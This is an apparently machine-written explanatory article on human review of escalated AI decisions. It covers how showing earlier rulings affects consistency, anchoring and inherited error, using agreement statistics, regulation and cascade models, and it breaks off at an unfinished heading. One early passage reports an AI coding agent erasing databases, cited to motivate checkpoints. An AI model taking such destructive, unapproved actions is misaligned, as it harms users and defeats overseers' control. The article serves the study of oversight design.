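# Showing Earlier Rulings to People Who Review Escalated AI Decisions: Consistency, Anchoring and Inherited Error

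## How an AI decision reaches a human reviewer, and what the reviewer can be shown

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to sort online posts, rank job applicants and assess insurance claims, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks on a computer. They commonly send a case to a person when the system is unsure, when a mistake would be serious, or when somebody objects to the result. Such a case is an escalated decision, and the person who rules on it is the reviewer.

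Two reviewers with the same training and the same rulebook can rule in opposite ways on similar cases, which is unfair to whoever gets the stricter ruling. Courts have long handled this problem by consulting their earlier decisions, and an organisation that reviews AI decisions can do the same. It can store its past rulings, search them for cases that resemble the new one, and show those to the reviewer. A precedent is an earlier ruling on a different but similar case, used as guidance. Precedents might make rulings more consistent without making them more accurate, and they might lead reviewers to repeat old mistakes.

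### From the machine to the reviewer and into the files

Suppose a woman overhears an ethnic slur on a bus and quotes it in a post, word for word, to condemn the man who used it. The social network runs every new post through a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, and the classifier gives this one a 62 per cent chance of being hate speech. The company has set its software to remove anything above 90 per cent and to leave up anything below 30. In between, the software abstains and puts the post in a queue for human reviewers. (The numbers are invented, but a system that abstains when unsure needs some cut-off of this kind.)

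Low confidence is only one reason a case reaches a reviewer. The company may send certain cases to a person whatever the score, such as posts by candidates during an election, because an error there would do more damage. The user may also start a review herself by appealing. If the classifier had scored her post at 95 per cent, the software would have removed it at once, and a reviewer would have seen it only if she appealed. That reviewer would have had to decide whether to reverse a removal already on the record, whereas a reviewer working through the queue decides a case that is still open.

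The reviewer reads the post, consults the rules and decides. The company carries out the ruling and files it with the post and any reasons the reviewer wrote down. The company has a case base if it searches these files for similar cases whenever a new one comes in, and only a log if nobody opens them until an auditor asks. Old rulings in a log have no influence on new ones.

With AI agents, which plan and act through software tools, the reviewer is usually judging an action that has not happened yet. For example, an agent working on a firm's billing software might decide to delete a table in the live database, which would be hard to undo. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites database erasures by an agent from the coding company Replit. The usual safeguard is a checkpoint, which *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026)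 defines as a point at which execution pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or some other input. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing the checkpoints into a specification outside the agent, so that the pause does not depend on the agent's restraint. A separate software layer between the agent and its tools enforces the limits and records what happened as audit events. In the billing example, the developer sees the proposed deletion and allows or refuses it, and the answer goes into the record. That record is a log in the terms used above, and somebody would still have to build the search that turns it into a case base.

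The moderator has no stake in the post, while the developer is the agent's own user and wants the job finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, identify this double role of user and reviewer as a weakness. An agent may ask for permission repeatedly during a task, and people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

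Permission requests are also only part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar and her colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use agents in their professional work, and found that they set limits before the agent starts, plan jointly with it, watch it as it works and check the result afterwards. The permission request most resembles an escalated decision, because it involves a definite question and an answer that can be stored. Some developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and the researchers sought out heavy users, so the study cannot show how common such habits are. It does raise the concern that a busy reviewer could use precedents as another shortcut.

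### Rules, prior verdicts and precedents

Besides the case itself, the moderator who opens the bus post might see a written rule to remove slurs that attack people but allow slurs quoted to condemn them. She might see a prior verdict (an earlier decision on this post), such as the classifier's 62 per cent or a colleague's removal that the user has now appealed. She might also see a precedent, such as a ruling from March in which another reviewer kept up a teacher's post that repeated a pupil's slur to report bullying.

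A rule, a prior verdict and a precedent make different demands on the reviewer. She has to work out what a rule implies for the case in front of her. A prior verdict on that case already answers her question, so she can adopt it without thinking. A precedent is a ruling on a different case, so she must judge whether the teacher's post and the bus post are alike in the respects that matter. She can go wrong with a precedent by following a mistaken ruling or by following a sound one that does not fit.

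For this reason, a finding about one of them may not hold for the others. Mitchell and her colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own, but that finding is about prior verdicts. Precedents might influence reviewers less, because comparing cases makes them think and gives them a respectable reason to rule differently. They might equally influence reviewers more, because a past ruling by a human colleague, with reasons attached, has an authority that a bare score lacks. Settling this requires experiments in which people see precedents. A wrong precedent can also do more damage than a wrong prior verdict, because it can lead to errors in every later case that resembles it instead of only one.

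A display of earlier rulings can also act as a recommendation. If the software counts the rulings in similar cases and shows "nine of ten similar posts were removed", the reviewer has in effect been advised to remove the current post. An experiment that tests such a display measures the combined influence of the precedents and the recommendation.

The organisation decides how much force a precedent has. A reviewer must follow the outcome of a binding precedent once she accepts that it applies, but she may read an advisory precedent and ignore it. Even under a binding system, she can distinguish the earlier case, which means declining to follow it because the present one differs in a way that matters. She might say, for instance, that the teacher was reporting to parents while the woman on the bus was addressing the public. Reviewers will argue about whether such a difference should count.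 A more drastic option is overruling, in which someone with the authority to do so declares the old ruling wrong and it stops guiding later cases.

### Agreement is not correctness

Consistency is the degree to which like cases receive like rulings, whoever decides and whenever. Accuracy is the degree to which rulings match the correct outcome, under a standard independent of past rulings. The two can come apart completely:

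> Correct ruling on the bus post: keep.
>
> Reviewer A: remove. Reviewer B: remove. Reviewer C: remove.

Agreement here is perfect and accuracy is zero.

Copying an earlier ruling can raise agreement between reviewers without improving accuracy. Suppose two reviewers each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases right and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree in 68 per cent. If the second reviewer instead repeats the first's rulings, agreement rises to 100 per cent while accuracy stays at 80. A manager who tracked only agreement would see this as an improvement, but both reviewers would now be wrong in 20 per cent of cases instead of 4, and the second would no longer catch any of the first's errors.

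The definition of accuracy requires a standard "independent of past rulings", which is hard to find in practice. In the database example, events may supply one, because approving the deletion was a mistake if it destroyed records the firm needed. Events will seldom show whether a post should have stayed up, but a platform can ask a panel of experts to judge a sample of posts without seeing the earlier rulings. If the platform checks new rulings only against old ones, it is measuring consistency again rather than accuracy.

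Three more terms describe how reviewers and their rulings go wrong. Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen value or verdict on a later judgment, beyond what it deserves as evidence. A reviewer who leans towards the verdict of a classifier with an excellent record on such posts may therefore be reasoning well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Entrenchment occurs when an early wrong ruling persists and spreads because later rulings copy it. Unlike the other two, which affect one person's judgment, entrenchment affects a whole body of rulings. It can happen even when reviewers are careful, because a reviewer who follows a binding precedent as instructed will repeat its error.

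### What people expect precedents to do

The hopeful view is that precedents fill gaps in written rules. For example, "Allow slurs that a user quotes in order to condemn them" doesn't specify whether the user has to state her disapproval or can just imply it. Without precedents, thirty reviewers may each decide this privately and reach several different answers. A ruling on a concrete post gives them all the same answer. If a senior colleague made that ruling slowly and carefully, it should improve accuracy as well as consistency, because the reviewers have only a minute per case. If the ruling turns out to be bad, the organisation can find it and overrule it, which it can hardly do with thirty reviewers' unspoken habits.

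Sceptics expect the same tired reviewer to read the precedent's outcome and skip the comparison with her own case. Her ruling then joins the case base as another precedent. After ten such rulings, the eleventh reviewer sees ten people who seem to agree, although only one exercised judgment and the other nine copied. Any error in the first ruling now looks better supported than it did at first, and fewer people will think to challenge it.

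Both sides predict that agreement will rise, so a rise doesn't show which side is right. A more revealing test is to show reviewers a wrong or ill-fitting precedent and count how many reject it.

### What the law asks of human review

Lawmakers have so far focused mostly on how the reviewer deals with the machine's output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and public services. Mitchell and colleagues summarize it as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias and over-reliance, and intervene or disregard, override or reverse the output. They object that such governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision point.

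Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets out in more detail what a real review requires. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for meaningful human review, which the deployer (the organisation using the tool) must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, must have enough information to understand the output and its limits, and must not default to that output. The Act expressly excludes content moderation, so it does not cover the case of the woman with the bus post. It would not ordinarily cover the deletion of a billing table either.

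The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing on the implementing rules for 26 October, and the attorney general adopted a final draft on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, if a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer looks at it before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the result. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has decided against the tool's output also helps, which gives employers a reason to record their overrides. In a worked example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews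 every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, though she can probably rebut it if she can document her review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

The presumption concerns influence, which is different from anchoring. A manager who gives a good score its proper weight is influenced by it without being biased, and one who agrees with the score may have reached the same view from the interviews alone. The presumption determines only whether the Act covers the tool, not whether anyone decided badly or discriminated. It was not in force in early December 2026. Staney reports that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

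California's regulations, which start on the same day, apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business's use of a tool doesn't meet that test if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who meets these conditions when reviewing a score can therefore take a hiring tool out of California's rules, even though looking at the score presumptively brings the tool within Colorado's.

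These rules don't clearly cover precedents. The Colorado legislators' definition of meaningful review forbids defaulting to the system's output but doesn't forbid defaulting to an earlier human ruling. The presumption doesn't seem to cover an old decision about another applicant, because that decision isn't a score for the present one, though a display such as "resembles twelve rejected applicants" might well count as a classification. The harder problem arises when a rejected applicant asks for human review. The employer must then confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in that review. If a company uses machine learning to find similar past cases, the search itself might be forbidden assistance. The company could argue that the Act's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes databases, as well as tools that solely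 organise or present information for human review. That argument would be much weaker for software that also ranks the past cases by how strongly they support rejection.

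## How often reviewers disagree, and what reduces it without precedents

Building a case base takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if reviewers disagree often and precedents work better than simpler remedies, such as asking a second person. An organisation can measure disagreement by having two reviewers rule on the same cases independently and comparing their rulings.

### Measuring agreement

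Suppose two reviewers each decide the same 100 appeals against an AI system's decisions:

| | Reviewer B upholds | Reviewer B overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A upholds | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Reviewer A overturns | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

A and B give the same ruling in 85 of the 100 cases, so their raw agreement is 85 per cent. Much of that could be chance, because both uphold nearly all cases, and two people who do that will mostly agree even if neither reads the cases. If A upheld 88 per cent of cases at random and B upheld 87 per cent, both would uphold 76.6 per cent (0.88 × 0.87) and both would overturn 1.6 per cent (0.12 × 0.13), giving about 78 per cent agreement by chance alone.

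Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

> kappa = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The kappa of 0.31 is closer to what people appealing would experience than the 85 per cent agreement rate is. At least one reviewer wanted to overturn the decision in 20 cases, but both did in only 5 of them. Of the 12 people who won their appeal with Reviewer A, 7 would have lost with Reviewer B.

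Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the reviewers had both upheld 43 cases and both overturned 42, with the same 15 splits, raw agreement would still be 85 per cent but kappa would be about 0.70. A manager should therefore be careful when comparing kappas from two queues with very different overturn rates.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead: it is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected between pairs drawn at random from all the rulings. Here there are 175 rulings to uphold and 25 to overturn, so random pairs would differ about 22 per cent of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32. For two reviewers and a yes-or-no ruling, this adds little to kappa. Alpha is more useful when there are many reviewers, when some of them skipped cases, or when they score on a scale, because it can treat scores of 5 and 1 as a bigger disagreement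 than scores of 5 and 4.

A reviewer can also disagree with herself. An organisation can measure this by putting an old case back in her queue once she has had time to forget it. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites two such results from earlier research. Pathologists' two ratings of the same biopsy had a correlation of only 0.61, and software experts' two estimates of the completion time for the same task differed by 71 per cent. If reviewers often reverse themselves on identical cases, at least some of the disagreement between them is noise rather than a difference of views.

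### Disagreement over posts and proposals

Few people have measured how often content moderators disagree. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) knew of only two direct attempts when they wrote *Venire*. Both asked moderators to rule on old comments from large Reddit forums. In an audit by Lucas and colleagues, pairs of moderators disagreed on 23 per cent of 222 comments. Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters, was 0.46. Raw agreement was lower than in the worked example above, but kappa was higher because the rulings were less lopsided, which made chance agreement lower. An earlier audit by Koshy's group found 13 per cent disagreement on 134 comments. In more than a quarter of cases in both audits, the moderators' new rulings differed from what the forum had done.

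Moderators may not notice how often they disagree. Most of the eight moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought disagreements were fairly rare, usually because their team was small or their rules were simple. One, from the debating forum r/ChangeMyView, pointed out that moderators hardly ever learn about each other's decisions.

Labelling AI outputs as safe or unsafe is a similar task, but the closest figures here are for human-written comments. In a public dataset of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, five people rated each comment for toxicity. When Koshy and colleagues converted the ratings to yes or no, the raters split three to two on 30 per cent of the comments tested. The survey did not clearly define toxicity, which may have increased disagreement. Agreement on AI outputs could be higher or lower, because labellers may have to judge whether instructions are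 dangerous as well as whether the wording is offensive.

A clearer rule doesn't eliminate disagreement. The same researchers recruited 34 crowdworkers, taught them r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness with worked examples, and had them apply it to real comments from the forum. Their accuracy figures imply that on about 39 per cent of the 200 test comments, fewer than five out of six raters ruled the same way. Users had reported these comments, so they were probably harder to judge than average, but that also makes them more like escalated cases.

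Experts agreed much less often when choosing between research proposals. For the benchmark of AI research judgment in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by a language model. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. Two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

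The benchmark they eventually published has a much better figure, 77 per cent, partly because the team dropped hard cases. They kept a pair only if a researcher was strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The 77 per cent is based on scores from researchers outside the discussion, sometimes a different one for each proposal in the pair. Baig and colleagues report that the usual method, which requires one outsider who scored both, gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the pairs. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, which needs reliable answers, but it doesn't help an organisation with a review queue, because the close calls are the cases its AI system escalates.

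### Mistakes and differences of values

Some disagreements arise because one person made a mistake, and others because people who understood the case wanted different things. A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded TASTE discussions by their main cause, which gives a rough idea of the proportions. In 17 per cent, somebody had misread the proposal, and in another 9 per cent, somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct errors like these.

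By contrast, 21 per cent of disagreements came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Preferring a simple project that is sure to work over a bold one is not a mistake that a colleague could point out. The largest category, at 23 per cent, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. One of the researchers may well have been wrong, but nobody could yet say which. Most of the rest came from confusing text, unclear prompts or miscellaneous causes.

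Moderation has the same mixture. One moderator in the Venire study came across a comment in which a user called another a Marxist, and couldn't decide whether that was an insult or just a description. Some people would take offence and others wouldn't, so reading the comment more carefully won't settle the question, and the forum has to choose a policy. A precedent could record that choice and save the next moderator from making it again, but it wouldn't help a moderator who misread the comment.

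Some disagreement may also be worth keeping. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that people's moral judgments vary with their politics, education and experiences, so a method that makes reviewers' decisions more alike may push minority views out of those decisions. They accept this in settings such as insurance, where a customer's answer shouldn't depend on who handles the file. For more subjective judgments, they recommend finding out why people disagree before trying to reduce the disagreement.

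### Bringing more people into the decision

The obvious remedy is to have a panel decide, but panels take more of reviewers' time. Koshy's group built Venire to reserve panels for the cases that need them most. Moderation logs usually contain one decision per case, so they don't show which cases moderators would disagree on. Venire uses a model trained on the log to predict how each moderator on the team would rule on a new comment. It recommends a panel vote if the predictions are split, or if most of them differ from the decision a moderator has just made. Moderators can't see how their colleagues voted until they have voted themselves.

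The researchers tested the idea by simulation. For each comment in the toxicity dataset, they picked one of the five ratings at random as the first decision. If the comment went to a panel, they drew a second rating, and a third to break any tie. They then checked whether the result matched the majority of all five raters. Sending just over 30 per cent of comments to a panel did nearly as well as sending all of them. On the smaller r/ChangeMyView dataset, where the model had much less data to learn from, around 60 per cent had to go to a panel to do nearly as well. Since each panel needs one or two additional rulings, this means roughly 30 to 60 extra rulings per 100 cases on the first dataset and 60 to 120 on the second.

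How cases were chosen for a panel mattered a great deal. The best method was to call a panel when the first ruling contradicted the predicted majority. Picking the cases most likely to divide the team didn't improve consistency, because on an evenly split question the next reviewer is almost as likely to hold the minority view as the majority one. It did reveal more disagreements, which a team could use to rewrite its rules.

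Reviewers probably could not pick out the contentious cases themselves. The crowdworkers earned a bonus for predicting whether other raters would agree, and they were right 62 per cent of the time. Predicting agreement for every comment would have been right about 61 per cent of the time. The model did no better at this, so Venire's advantage lies more in spotting unusual rulings than contentious cases. Moderators also had practical worries, mainly about workload. One noted that if a panel takes three days, the post is gone and the ruling hardly matters.

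Venire settles panel cases by majority vote. Moderators can also discuss a case in a small chat window, but the simulations tested only the voting. Two other studies suggest that discussion has benefits that voting alone lacks. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested whether the same jury would decide similar cases the same way. Jurors who recognise one another may repeat what they did last time, so the researchers changed the pseudonyms that jurors saw to keep them from knowing they had already deliberated together. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the experiment involved 1,403 participants and 259 online trials, and juries that deliberated were consistent about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent when the researchers pooled the votes of people who had never talked.

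This study comes closer than the others to measuring consistency as defined earlier, because it uses similar cases and not just the same case twice. But Hu and colleagues found that juries were only as consistent as individuals deciding alone, so they take more people's time to get the same result. Part of the juries' consistency also came from group polarisation, in which the side with the early majority tended to harden its position. This can make juries consistent even when the early majority is wrong.

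In the TASTE study, the researchers' strongly confident preferences matched those of outsiders 59 per cent of the time before discussion and 68 per cent afterwards. Averaging their original scores with their partner's gave 57 per cent, so the conversation seems to have added something that pooling didn't. I would not lean on this comparison too heavily,

 because each figure rests on only 44 to 70 comparisons. Across all levels of confidence, agreement with outsiders was 53 per cent before discussion and 49 per cent after it. Discussion helped only where people came out of it feeling sure.

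### Changing how people decide alone

Panels and juries take several people's time on every case. Another approach is to have reviewers work together for a limited period, in the hope that they will decide more alike when they work alone again. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, tested this in a randomised trial with the health department for Seattle and King County. Half of the food safety inspectors joined a 16-week peer review programme, while the other half worked as usual. One day a week, each inspector in the programme visited restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations separately, then discussed their differences. Weekly meetings covered the parts of the health code that caused the most confusion.

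The paired inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time when looking at identical conditions. An inspection covers many items, so two inspectors have more chances to differ than two moderators ruling on one post. Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that people in both groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect 17 to 19 per cent more violations. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food safety programme, explain in an article that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the gap between lenient and strict inspectors narrowed.

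This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, since it comes from a randomised trial with professionals doing their real job. But although the number of citations varied less between inspectors, they may still be citing different things. In the worked example, the two reviewers overturned 12 and 13 cases but had only 5 in common. The higher number of citations could also mean either that inspectors found more real hazards or just that they became stricter about trivial ones.

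An algorithm can also influence reviewers who work alone. Grgić-Hlača's team asked 643 members of the public to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates in one of five ways. Two groups reviewed the apartments one at a time, one unaided and the other with a price estimate from a statistical model. The other three groups saw apartments in pairs. For one group, the software chose pairs at random. For the other two, it chose pairs that the participant had ranked differently from how most people would, and it notified one of these groups of the difference.

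| How participants reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Closer to the true price by | Closer to the average estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 29% | no significant change | no significant change |
| One at a time, with the model's estimate | 67% | $105,000 | $122,000 |
| Random pairs | 29% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Pairs ranked against the majority | 39% | $33,000 | $26,000 |
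| The same, with the majority's view stated | 43% | $28,000 | $26,000 |

Showing a random case next to the current one didn't help. Comparison helped only when the software chose a pair that exposed a possible mistake. The pairs were the participant's own estimates, not other people's rulings, so this wasn't a test of precedents, but it suggests that the choice of cases would matter in a precedent system too.

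The direct advice worked best. It made people more consistent because everyone saw the same number for the same apartment, so anyone who moved towards it also moved towards everyone else. It improved accuracy because the model was good. The majority's rankings were good too, and a model trained to predict them put apartments in the correct price order 88.5 per cent of the time. In a pilot on predicting criminal risk, where the advice was only 58 per cent accurate, it had no significant effect on consistency. It increased agreement on some cases, but on others it led people to abandon correct answers they had already given.

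### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

The apartment researchers could check accuracy because they knew the listing prices, but a moderation team has no independent measure of rudeness. Venire's simulations, for instance, counted a ruling as good if it matched the majority of raters, so a panel that moved closer to a mistaken majority would have counted as an improvement. Kappa likewise counts a mistake that everyone shares (statistical bias, as opposed to variance) as agreement.

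An experiment with AI judges shows how little substance there can be behind a consensus. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026),

 seven judges assessed whether candidate answers were correct, and most of their disagreement vanished after a single round in which they saw one another's verdicts and reasons. They might have persuaded each other with good arguments. To find out, the researchers repeated the round with invented colleagues, whose verdicts came from a random draw and whose reasons were empty templates. The draw produced "correct" 82 per cent of the time, to match the judges' usual rate, and all the judges saw the same invented opinions about a given answer. These random verdicts reproduced most of the effect.

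The judges can't have learned anything about the case from a random verdict. They were language models shown verdicts on the same case they were judging, and people reading precedents may behave differently. But researchers could use the same control with human reviewers by giving some of them past cases with randomly assigned outcomes. If agreement rose as much with those as with real rulings, the reviewers would be copying the outcomes rather than learning from the cases.

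## Models of when following earlier rulings helps and when it spreads errors

The AI judges in that experiment moved towards verdicts that contained no information. Real precedents usually contain some, because a person judged a similar case. How much a reviewer gains by following them depends on how reliable they are compared with her own judgment, and on whether the people who made those rulings were following someone else. A simple statistical model deals with reliability, and economists have built another model of what happens when people follow one another.

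### Mixing one's own judgment with past rulings

Suppose an airline's AI system settles claims for delayed luggage and passes the awkward ones to reviewers, who decide how much to pay. The correct payment for one claim is $300. Reviewers working alone would get this right on average, but with a standard deviation of $20, which gives a variance (s²) of 400. The software also shows the reviewer the average payment in similar past claims. That average may be systematically too high or too low for this claim by an amount b, the bias, either because the past claims were different or because past reviewers made a consistent mistake. The average also has random variance, v, since a slightly different set of past claims would have given a slightly different figure.

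If the reviewer gives the precedents a weight of w and her own judgment the remaining 1 − w, and the two have independent errors, the expected squared error of her payment is:

> error = w²(b² + v) + (1 − w)²s²

Raising w increases the error she takes over from the precedents and reduces the error she contributes herself. The total is lowest where these effects balance, at w(b² + v) = (1 − w)s², which gives:

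> w = s² / (s² + b² + v)

Say the precedents are $10 too high and have a variance of 25. The best weight is then 400/525, or about 0.76, and the expected squared error falls from 400 to about 95. In dollars, the typical error falls from $20 to just under $10. Now suppose the past payments were $40 too high instead, and the reviewer, who has no way of knowing this, keeps the same weight:

| Source of squared error | No precedents | Precedents $10 too high | Precedents $40 too high |
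|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the precedents | 0 | 58.0 | 928.8 |
| Random variation in the precedents | 0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Reviewer's own random error | 400 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Total | 400 | 95.2 | 966.0 |

The error is now about 966, more than twice what it would be without the precedents. But reviewers who see the same precedents differ only through their own random errors, so the spread between them stays at about 23 however bad the precedents are. A manager comparing their payments would find a standard deviation of less than $5 and might conclude that the system was working well, even though the payments clustered around $330. The manager cannot detect bad precedents by checking whether reviewers agree, because everyone who uses the precedents shares their bias. The manager could detect the bias by having a few reviewers decide without precedents, since their payments would average about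 $30 less, but would still miss any mistake that those reviewers also make on their own.

With the weight fixed at 0.76, the precedents reduce error if their bias is under $25 and increase it if the bias is larger. A reviewer who knew the precedents were off by $40, but not in which direction, would cut the weight to about 0.20. Her error would then be about 321, still lower than if she ignored them. Even poor precedents therefore help a reviewer who knows how poor they are. The damage comes from giving them too much weight, and anchoring in this model means any weight above the best one.

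Statisticians call this technique shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of related ones. Legal scholars have applied it to damages for pain and suffering, where similar injuries can bring very different awards. In *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, Bavli and Mozer illustrate the trade-off with a claim for which the correct award is $100,000. Awards of $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000 are right on average, while awards of $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000 are $5,000 too low on average. Most people would prefer the biased set, because its typical error is about $6,300 rather than $79,000. Earlier theoretical work concluded that showing past awards should improve accuracy unless the court chooses very unsuitable cases, and Bavli and Mozer tested this conclusion with mock jurors.

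Critics object that past awards may all be wrong in the same way. One of them, Mark Geistfeld, quoted by Bavli and Mozer, warned that courts might treat like cases alike only by giving all of them inappropriate awards. Bavli and Mozer's model doesn't resolve this objection, because it defines the correct award as the average that many juries would reach if they heard the same case without seeing past awards. If every jury undervalues a certain injury, the low figure counts as correct. Bavli and Mozer accept that real awards probably have some bias, but argue that their definition makes the test stricter, since any movement away from the juries' usual average counts against the precedents.

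The figure of 25 for v also assumes that past reviewers decided independently. It is the variance of the average of 16 of the airline's past payments, each with a variance of 400. If 15 of the reviewers had copied the first, the average would be no more reliable than a single payment, and v would be 400. A reviewer who still gave the precedents a weight of 0.76 would then have an expected squared error of about 313 instead of 95, even with a bias of only $10.

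### How a chain of reviewers settles on the wrong answer

An informational cascade occurs when someone who has seen earlier decisions does best to follow them whatever her own information suggests. For example, a moderator can only keep a post or remove it, so if the precedents outweigh her own impression even slightly, her impression has no effect on the recorded decision. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can lead a long line of sensible people into the same mistake. A reviewer who sets a payment can adjust it by a dollar at a time, so her own reading of the claim still affects the figure she files.

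In a simple model, moderators rule one after another on posts that all raise the same question, such as whether a user may quote a slur if her disapproval is only implied. The correct answer is either "keep" or "remove", and both are equally likely at the outset. Each moderator forms a private impression, which is right 70 per cent of the time and independent of everyone else's. She sees all the earlier rulings but not the impressions behind them.

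Ann goes first and follows her impression. Bob can infer her impression from her ruling. If his own matches, he rules the same way. If it doesn't, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol goes third. If Ann and Bob ruled differently, she knows that their impressions conflicted, so she follows her own impression, as Ann did. If both ruled "remove", she knows that Ann's impression was "remove" and that Bob's probably was too, though he may have tossed a coin. Even if Carol's own impression is "keep", by Bayes' rule there is still a 57 per cent chance that "remove" is correct, so she removes the post, as she would if her impression were "remove".

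Dan therefore learns nothing from Carol's ruling. He faces the same decision she did and makes it the same way, and so does everyone after him. The thousandth removal adds no more evidence than the third, although a moderator who opens the files will see a thousand rulings in agreement.

After the first two rulings, there is a 59.5 per cent chance that a correct cascade has begun, a 19.5 per cent chance that a wrong one has, and a 21 per cent chance that neither has, in which case the process starts again with the next two moderators. In the long run, about 75 per cent of chains settle on the right answer and 25 per cent on the wrong one. Moderators who never saw each other's rulings would be right 70 per cent of the time, so seeing earlier rulings improves accuracy by only about five points. If 25 moderators decided independently and the company took a majority vote, it would be wrong about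 2 per cent of the time, and with 101 it would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The moderators have enough information between them to answer the question, but most of it never gets into the record.

The moderators in this example are diligent and rational, but a little stubbornness would help. If those in Bob's position trusted their own impressions instead of tossing a coin, only about 16 per cent of chains would go wrong. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), which surveys the research since the original paper, explains more generally that overconfident people can improve a group's decisions by revealing what they privately think.

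Letting a slightly better moderator go first can lower the accuracy of the whole chain. If Ann's impressions were right 71 per cent of the time and everybody else's 70 per cent, Bob and all the others would always defer to her, and the chain would be right 71 per cent of the time instead of 75. The same would happen if all the moderators first saw a verdict from an AI that was slightly more accurate than they were. But if a specialist panel that gets 95 per cent of such questions right rules first, everyone who follows it will also be right 95 per cent of the time.

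A similar loss of private information occurs in financial forecasting. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2015) found that the more public information users viewed on Estimize, a website where people predict company earnings, the less weight they gave to what they knew themselves. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus forecast became less accurate. Forecasters choose from a range of numbers, so the loss doesn't require a strict cascade of yes-or-no decisions.

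### Courts that follow one another

Regional U.S. federal appeals courts don't have to follow one another's decisions, but they do read them. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models each court as having private information about how the Supreme Court interprets the law and seeing what other appeals courts have decided in similar cases. As decisions accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own information, so the courts may all adopt an interpretation that the Supreme Court would reject.

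Their example is a provision that six appeals courts had found constitutional before the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional. The later courts may have followed the earlier ones, or all six may have read the law the same way independently. A judge who doesn't know how the courts reached their decisions can't treat them as six separate pieces of evidence.

In theory, a cascade should be easy to break because it rests on only a couple of early impressions. A little new public evidence can be enough to make people use their own judgment again. Daughety and Reinganum argue that judicial cascades last anyway, because the correction would have to come from the Supreme Court. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that the Court must wait for an appeal and rarely reviews questions on which the lower courts agree. Herding therefore removes the disagreement that would have led to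 a review.

A company could give its own review system the same weakness by sending cases to senior staff only when reviewers disagree. Venire, the tool that recommends panel votes to moderators, could have this problem if it were trained on a log from a cascade. The model would predict that the whole team would copy the usual ruling, and the tool would not recommend a panel as long as the moderator on duty copied it too.

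### How new evidence can get back in

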